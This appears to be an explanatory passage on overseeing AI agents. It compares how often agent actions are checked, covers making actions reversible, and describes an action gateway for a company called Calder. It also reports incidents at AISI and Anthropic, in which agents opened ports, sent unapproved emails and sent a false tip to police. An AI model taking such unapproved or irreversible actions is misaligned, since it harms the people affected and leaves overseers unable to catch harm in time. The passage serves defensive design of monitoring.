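Suppose the agent opens a port, and an attacker needs 30 minutes to find it and copy a database. Hourly comparisons can take up to 75 minutes to find the open port, which may well be too late. Comparisons every five minutes would find it within 20 minutes, leaving at least ten minutes to close it. If the agent emails the database to the wrong person, $h$ is practically zero, and no schedule of comparisons is fast enough to prevent the harm.

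The delay also gives the agent time to repeat the mistake. If it sends an unapproved email every 15 minutes, it will have sent roughly 49 more by the time a daily comparison finds the first, or 97 in the worst case.

Calder can make some actions easier to undo. If its storage keeps deleted files for 30 days, a daily comparison leaves plenty of time to recover them. Calder could also hold outgoing emails for an hour so that someone can cancel one. When an action can't practically be undone or delayed, such as a payment that goes out immediately, the gateway has to check it before it happens.

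The police tip did little damage because it went to spam and no homicide investigator received it. If one had received it in July, they could have spent more than two months on a false lead before Anthropic told the police. AISI says that in several cases during its own incident, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Both organizations responded by preventing more actions in advance. AISI now requires a reason for giving a test internet access, and is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring is reliable. It also built tools that, in testing, blocked every case in its October report, although known cases are easier to block than new ones.

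Calder can't write a rule for every website where its agent might place an order or submit a form, so it has to limit which sites the agent can reach and send any order or form on those sites through the gateway.
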